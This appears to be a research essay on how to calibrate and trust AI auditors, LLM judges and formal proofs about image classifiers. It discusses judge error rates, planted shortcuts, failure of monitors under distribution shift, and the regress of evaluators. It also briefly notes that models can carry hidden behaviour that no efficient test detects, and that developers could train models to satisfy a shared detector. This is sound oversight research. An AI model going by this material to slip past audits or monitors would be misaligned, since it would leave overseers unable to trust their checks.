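The judge in the first row passes everything, so it is 90% accurate but provides no information. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to a judge's usefulness, and it is a poor guide to bias too. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so its uncorrected scores can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 10 points.

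Dorner and colleagues tested the limit using exam questions and chatbot comparisons, with judges such as GPT-4. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the gain somewhat, taking it slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. The experiments date from 2024, but the proof does not depend on the models used.

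The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than the target's task, and deciding whether an explanation mentions the sea is probably easier than identifying a gull. The limit also covers only unbiased methods and human labels drawn at random, so methods that accept some bias, such as the one from Shen and colleagues, could in principle do better.

Choosing which outputs people label can also save some labeling work. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. It draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and has people label the one in which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. This matched the accuracy of random selection with 32.5% fewer human labels. But if the other models share the judge's mistakes, their agreement with the judge is a poor guide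 to which subset will represent its agreement with people.

Using no human labels requires a stronger assumption. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labellers, on the assumption that their errors are unrelated once the true label and observable features, such as how hard the text is to label, are held fixed. This is more plausible than assuming completely unrelated errors, but it would fail if the labellers shared a shortcut that those features did not capture.

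### Planting a shortcut

To calibrate an auditor that gives verdicts on whole models, such as "this classifier relies on the background", the developer needs models whose reliance on a feature is already known, rather than labelled outputs. The developer can make such models by planting a shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags.

The developer has to confirm that each model relies on its planted cue, since a network may ignore the cue if something else predicts the label more easily. The developer also trains models on images in which the cue is equally common in every class. The auditor examines both kinds of model without being told which is which. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed models it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound models it clears.

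Measuring an auditor's sensitivity precisely takes many flawed models. If the auditor detects 18 of 20, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%, it would have to detect 59 out of 59. Training that many small image classifiers is feasible, but training that many large models could be prohibitively expensive. Planting errors in outputs is cheaper, and Khan and colleagues tested their vision-language judges that way.

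Planted cues may also be easier to find than natural ones. A yellow square or a hospital tag looks the same in every picture, has sharp edges and is easy to name. A natural shortcut might be a slight difference in lighting. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes better than the blurred background, so a detection rate measured on tags alone would have overstated how well it detects blur.

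The difference between an auditor's detection rates for planted and natural shortcuts matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose 30% of a developer's classifiers have a natural shortcut, and the auditor clears 95% of the sound ones. If it detects 90% of natural shortcuts, the same rate as for planted ones, a classifier it clears has a 4% chance of having one. If it detects only 40% of natural shortcuts, the chance is 21%.

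Planting shortcuts of the kind the developer suspects, at several strengths, would help calibrate the auditor. Serianni and colleagues' versions of Waterbirds, which vary how often the background matches the bird, would be suitable. Running the auditor on models trained on them would show how strongly a model must rely on the background before the auditor detects it.

### Editing the input

A controlled edit, such as a background swap, tests whether the audited model's decision on a single image depends on the edited feature. The developer can swap the backgrounds of a few hundred images, record whether each decision depended on the background, and compare the auditor's verdicts with those results. UNMASK's rewritten sentences are the equivalent for text.

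The weak point is the editor, which is usually another neural network. Any water it leaves behind can hide the target's reliance on water. If it damages the bird's outline, the target may change its answer for a reason unrelated to the background. The editor can also share a fault with the auditor. If both treat a gull's reflection as part of the gull, the edit will leave the reflection in place and the target will still answer "waterbird" because of it. The test will then wrongly support the auditor's finding that the background didn't matter.

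The developer can measure some of this by using the same editor to replace the water with different water. If the target changes its answer on 14% of images when water becomes forest, and on 9% when it becomes other water, most of the changes in the forest test probably come from the editing itself or from details of the scene. The 5-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of switching from water to land, provided both kinds of edit disturb the picture about equally.

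People can also check whether any water is left in the edited images and whether the gull still looks like a gull, but they can't see what the classifier relied on.

### Error rates that do not transfer

An auditor's error rates depend on what it is judging, so rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers from two language models on exam questions in mathematics and biology. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

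| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The differences in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance. Fiedler chose the two subjects to contrast a fairly good case with a bad one, and reports more mixed results for other subjects.

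This quantity is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a poor judge magnifies any mismatch. Suppose a developer retrains the bird classifier and the true share of explanations that cite the background stays at 9.3%. The new explanations have a different style, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge now flags 16.5%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 15.4%. The developer would wrongly conclude that retraining had made the classifier worse. With a denominator of 0.09, a one-point error in specificity could shift the result by up to 11 points.

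Fiedler reports a real case in which reusing error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In simulations with a weak judge and a large enough mismatch, the correction was less accurate than the raw verdicts. Prediction-powered inference held up better because it used labels from each model.

An auditor's error rate on one dataset may also not hold on another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels in collections of photographs, and counted a label as wrong when both models flagged it. On four sets of ImageNet photographs that people had already relabelled, the pair caught 40% to 72% of the wrong labels. Guo then applied the pair to ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified.

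The judges called 4.0% of ImageNet-A's labels wrong. Correcting this figure with the judges' error rates on random ImageNet pictures gives about 3%. On pictures that many classifiers get wrong, the judges had flagged about 11% of the correct labels, and correcting with that rate gives a negative number, so the best estimate is zero. But when a person labelled a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, 14 (10%) of the 140 labels that the person could decide on were wrong. The judges had caught one of the 14, a sensitivity of 7%, which is far below any of the four values measured beforehand.

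A developer can guard against this by checking a fresh sample whenever the target or the data change. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* acknowledges that its labeller scored one model's altered outputs without first being checked on them, and that for another model, agreement was measured on the same examples used to adjust the labeller. The blind sample of 120 answers was meant to provide the missing checks.

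### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so even a low rate of human error can distort the results. Suppose a judge is perfect, 9.3% of explanations cite the background, and people mislabel 5% of explanations at random. People will then say that 13.4% cite the background. The judge will have flagged only 66% of those, so its sensitivity will appear to be 0.66 instead of 1. Prediction-powered inference would change the judge's accurate estimate of 9.3% to 13.4%.

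Human errors can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. If people and the judge both miss a faint strip of water, the judge's error counts as a correct answer.

Errors of this size are realistic. Two teams had people recheck the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. One found 11.1% of the labels wrong and the other 15.7%, and Guo reports that the teams disagree on 14% of the pictures. On a random sample, the first team's labels confirmed only 36% of the errors that the second team had found, compared with 68% of those that the two AI judges found. The teams disagree partly because one had people draw boxes around every object, while the other had them accept or reject classes that models proposed.

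A developer can calibrate the people who label the samples in the same way as the auditor, by mixing in cases with known answers. When Guo did this, the labeller missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and raised no false alarms. The same person had found 41% of the labels wrong in the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from outside ImageNet. Correcting for the misses raised the estimate to 57%, but the interval ran from 40% to 90% because there were only 14 test cases.

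## Can proof, or anything else, end the regress?

A chain of auditors begins with a model that someone assumes to be sound, and calibration begins with human labels that someone assumes to be right. The worry that any such starting point is arbitrary can take the form of an argument:

1. An auditor's verdict gives a developer good reason to believe something about the target only if the developer knows that the auditor is reliable on cases like these.
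2. The developer can know this only by checking the auditor.
3. A check provides this knowledge only if the developer knows that the check is reliable too, which takes a further check.

The developer would therefore need to complete an endless series of checks before believing the first verdict. Nobody can do that, so no audit could justify a conclusion.

### Three ways out

Ancient Greek sceptics used this kind of argument against knowledge in general, and philosophers have three standard replies.

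Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, so a chain of reasons can stop. An audit stops this way when the developer accepts a set of human labels, or a model from a trusted source, without further checks. The developer should be able to explain why that is a good place to stop. If the explanation is that someone tested the labels, the test adds another link to the chain.

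Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another, like crossing words in a crossword. The equivalent for an audit is a group of auditors whose verdicts fit together. But their agreement is evidence that they are right only if they would probably have disagreed when wrong, and someone has to check that claim about their errors.

Infinitists accept the endless chain. This sounds hopeless for a developer with a deadline, but a little probability makes it less so. Suppose that an approved auditor is reliable with probability 95% if its checker is reliable, and 50% if its checker is not. Then

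P(auditor reliable) = 0.50 + 0.45 × P(checker reliable)

and the same formula applies to the checker's own checker, and so on. After three steps the answer lies between 83% and 92%, whatever one assumes about the last checker. After six steps the range is less than a point wide, at about 91%. Distant checkers hardly matter, so nobody has to complete the chain.

The result is very different if the models share their faults. Suppose an auditor approved by an unreliable checker is never reliable, because both have the same shortcut. The 50% becomes 0, and after three steps the answer could be anything from 0 to 86%, depending entirely on the last checker. So the length of the chain matters much less than these two probabilities, which a developer can learn only from cases where the truth is known.

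### Validation chains and ungrounded evaluators

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) describes the regress as an infinite validation chain. Many methods for grading experts without an answer key start with settings for how often the experts are likely to err. Someone has to check that those settings suit the case, then check that check, and so on.

He proposes to avoid the regress by using only arithmetic on the experts' answers. Suppose an auditor labels 500 of 1,000 images "water" and 500 "land". Its report card would list how many images really show water, how many of those it labeled correctly, and how many of the land images it labeled correctly. Before anyone sees the labels, there are 167,668,501 possible report cards. Once the labels are known, the number of correct "water" labels can be anything from 0 to 500, and so can the number of correct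 "land" labels, which leaves 501 × 501, or 251,001, possible report cards.

Anyone can verify that count without further assumptions, so this chain does end. But the remaining report cards include one with full marks and one with none. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that without the answer key, one can establish whether an evaluation is consistent but not whether it is true.

Corrada-Emmanuel's later method for grading three judges from their votes gets much further by assuming that their errors are unrelated, and it includes a partial check on that assumption. A judge's accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, so if the equations produce an irrational number, the assumption was false. But he notes that the equations also produce fractions for some judges whose errors are related, and that users have to establish whether the method works each time they apply it.

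Mahran argues that the trouble with a regress of evaluators is "not length but grounding". He ranks evaluators by how finely they can tell inputs apart. An evaluator can sort 1,000 images into at most 1,000 classes, so a series of ever finer evaluators has to end. But at each step the developer relies on an evaluator that nobody has certified as adequate. Any claim that an evaluator had reached the top of this ranking would have to come from one below it.

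The conclusion seems right, but the main obstacle is that the developer lacks assurance that an auditor's labels are correct, and a sharper auditor could also get them wrong. A simple program that compares files bit by bit can tell any two different images apart, which puts it at the top of this ranking, but it can't identify which images show water. Mahran accepts that a system able to copy its input makes every possible distinction, and that this doesn't make it competent.

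### Does trust need a certificate?

Philosophers called reliabilists reject the first premise. They think a reliable thermometer can give someone knowledge of the temperature even if that person has never tested it. This is little help in an audit, because a developer with a good auditor and one with a bad auditor would be equally confident, and a regulator would want evidence from both.

The third premise is weaker because it treats reliability as something a developer either knows or doesn't know. In practice, limited doubt about the check leads to limited doubt about the result. Suppose an auditor's labels match people's labels on 190 of 200 images. If people mislabelled at most 4 of the 200, the auditor labelled between 186 and 194 correctly, or 93% to 97%.

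The claim of "at most 4" errors needs evidence too, but a rough recheck may be enough. If the recheck finds 2 errors and could plausibly have missed 2 more, the limit still holds. Each further check has less uncertainty to resolve. A measured error rate can therefore justify trust without a certificate for everything it depends on.

The checker also does not have to be more capable than the auditor overall. For example, someone who cannot tell a gull from a tern can still see whether there is water behind the bird.

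The condition "on cases like these" in the first premise is much harder to satisfy. Guo's test on ImageNet-A showed that a sensitivity measured on one collection of photographs may not hold on another, and a developer cannot sample next year's images. Cryptographic results even show that models can have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. A proof is attractive because it covers every input, including those nobody has thought to test.

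### What a proof about a network needs

A typical proof shows that for every input with one stated property, the network's output has another. The proof program, or solver, writes each neuron as a small set of equations. The most common kind of neuron, a ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The solver combines these equations with the opposite of the claim and searches for numbers that satisfy all of them. Any such numbers describe a counterexample, and if the solver can show that none exist, the claim is proved.

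The solver is also a program and may have bugs, but this is a fairly small worry. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, and some solvers can write out their proofs for a much simpler program to check.

For records in a table, a developer can state directly that a network ignores sex by specifying that any two records that differ only in that column must get the same output. Even this is a narrow claim, because other columns may still reveal a person's sex. A photograph has no column for water, so someone would have to define water in terms of pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that people who could write down what correctness means would probably not need a neural network.

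In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a second network to supply the missing definition. Their example is a self-driving car that must brake at stop signs. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a stop sign, so they train a detector, which they call a specification network. The claim to verify becomes "if the detector finds a stop sign, the driving network brakes". The solver writes both networks as equations and treats them as one problem.

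### An exact proof with an uncertain meaning

For the bird classifier, the claim might be that whenever the detector labels an image "water", the target's answer does not change if forest replaces the background. A toy version is small enough to prove by hand. Describe each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: k for how much the bill looks like a waterbird's, b for how blue the background is, and r for how rippled it is. The detector labels the background "water" if b is at least 0.5. The target answers "waterbird" if

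k + max(0, r − 2b) > 0.5

and "landbird" otherwise. In a forest, b and r are both 0.

If the detector's label is "water", then 2b is at least 1. Since r is at most 1, r − 2b cannot be positive, so the second term is 0, as it is in a forest. The target's output therefore depends only on the bill in both pictures, so it is the same in both. This proves the claim for every possible picture of this kind.

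| Landbird with k = 0.3 | b | r | Detector's label | Target's answer | Answer with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a blue lake | 0.8 | 0.9 | Water | Landbird | Landbird |
| By a grey sea | 0.2 | 0.9 | Land | Waterbird | Landbird |
| In a dry field under blue sky | 0.7 | 0.0 | Water | Landbird | Landbird |

The target has a water shortcut, since it misclassifies the landbird by the grey sea as a waterbird. The proof is still correct, because the claim only covers images the detector labels "water", and it labels the grey sea "land". The claim also covers the dry field, which the detector labels "water" although it contains none. If the detector never used the label "water", the claim would be true of every target.

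The proof is still useful because it replaces a question about the target that people cannot answer by looking at pictures with a question about the detector that they can answer that way. If changing the background changes the target's answer on an image of real water, the detector must have missed the water. So if the detector has a sensitivity of 90% on some population of water images, changing the background can change the target's answer on at most 10% of them.

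The developer has to measure the sensitivity separately for each class of bird. The useless auditor that inferred the background from the bird never found water behind a landbird, so with that auditor as the detector, the limit for landbirds would be 100%. With real photographs, the developer also needs a way to replace the background. If a network does this, the proof must include its equations too, and someone has to check that it removes all the water.

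### What have such proofs shown so far?

Xie and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using very small networks. For the traffic signs, they shrank the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels and used a target with three hidden layers of 12 neurons. One claim they tested was that whenever a detector for a particular sign or digit fires, the target gives the same answer. They checked this on 50 pairs of networks for each dataset.

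The solver proved the claim for all 50 traffic-sign pairs, but it found counterexamples for 49 of the 50 digit pairs and ran out of time on the other. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic-sign pictures explains the difference. Detectors that never fired would also explain it, and the paper reports no accuracy figures that would rule this out. Before relying on such a proof, a developer should at least check that the detector fires on real examples.

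Failed proofs may be more informative, because a person can look at the counterexample. When the researchers asked whether the target was always confident in its answers, the solver's counterexamples looked like random noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, and counted an input as realistic only if the rebuilt image was close to the original. The counterexamples they show from this setup look much more like digits. But the autoencoder then determines which inputs count as realistic, so a proof would not cover any real photograph that the autoencoder rebuilt badly.

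To avoid shared errors, Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data from the target, and preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference detectors. With a public detector, every developer's claim would mean the same thing, and outsiders could test the detector once for everybody. But every audit would then have the same blind spots, and developers could train their models to satisfy the detector.

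The available tools are another limitation. The researchers had to extend an existing solver because it could not handle claims about several networks at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises the field's standard format for the same restriction.

### Proofs about concepts

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP instead of training a detector for each concept. A developer can write claims such as "if the target answers 'truck', the image is more strongly associated with wheels than with ears". The strength of the association is the usual CLIP similarity between the concept's description and the image.

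The solver couldn't handle a proof that included CLIP's whole image encoder, so Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map from the target's features to CLIP's, much as LADDER does, and measure the concepts on the mapped features. If w is the target's list of features, the map is z = Mw + d, where M and d are constants. The target's final layer is also linear, so the search for a counterexample becomes a linear problem, which takes at most a few seconds per claim.

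They state that the proof is sound only relative to this interpretation of the concepts. To test the interpretation, they chose comparisons that should hold for each class, such as wheels ranking above wings for trucks, and counted how often they held on test images. Most held consistently, but comparisons involving text on trucks did not. So what the proof means depends on a statistical check with labelled photographs.

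The map can also carry the target's mistakes into the check. The target classified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified it correctly when given the photograph, but also labelled it a ship when given the target's features through the map. LADDER's scores have the same weakness.

The choice of inputs is another problem. Mangal and colleagues take the images that the target assigns to a class and record the lowest and highest value of each of the target's 512 features. The proof covers every combination of values within those limits. Many of these combinations may not correspond to any photograph, and a new photograph could fall outside the limits. A counterexample is also a list of 512 numbers instead of a picture, so nobody can look at it to see what went wrong.

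Even a successful proof would only rank associations. A proof that "webbed feet" scores higher than "water" whenever the target answers "waterbird" would not show that the target ignores water. That would require a proof that compares the target's answers before and after the background changes.

Later work also relies on learned descriptions of images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks driving networks over a learned eight-dimensional space instead of thousands of pixels. One of its claims is that the controller always turns right if the image indicates a right turn. Which images indicate a right turn again depends on what a network has learned.

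*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues, 2026) would let large pretrained models draft a specification but not approve it. It calls for independent checks that the draft is free of contradictions, traces back to a stated requirement and fits the system's observed behaviour. A perception network should also report "unknown" when it is too uncertain, so that later steps don't treat a guess as a fact. If a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. This limits the damage from a wrong specification, provided the monitor notices the problem.

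### Checks that people can read

People can read a rule written as code, such as one of UNMASK's patterns, and see what it tests without collecting labelled examples. A water detector has no short text to read, so people can only judge it by its results.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary programs. It translates a program, the developer's requirement and assumptions about the program's environment into the language of a proof tool. Nobody has formally verified every translation, so the paper does not claim an end-to-end proof. But users can inspect the translated versions to see what the tool proved, and those who can't read formal logic can judge familiar test cases instead.

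Another option is to set the attribute when making the data, as in Waterbirds. A developer could cut out 1,000 birds, paste each onto the same 100 scenes and run the target on all 100,000 pictures. If the target gives each bird the same answer in every scene, that proves its answers do not depend on the scene for these birds and scenes. The proof requires no solver or detector, and anyone can check whether a scene shows water by looking at it.

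The proof would not cover other birds or scenes beyond the 100. If the developer had drawn the scenes at random from a large collection, they could also conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the scenes in that collection would change the answer for any of these birds. That would still not show how the target behaves on photographs that are not cut-and-paste composites.
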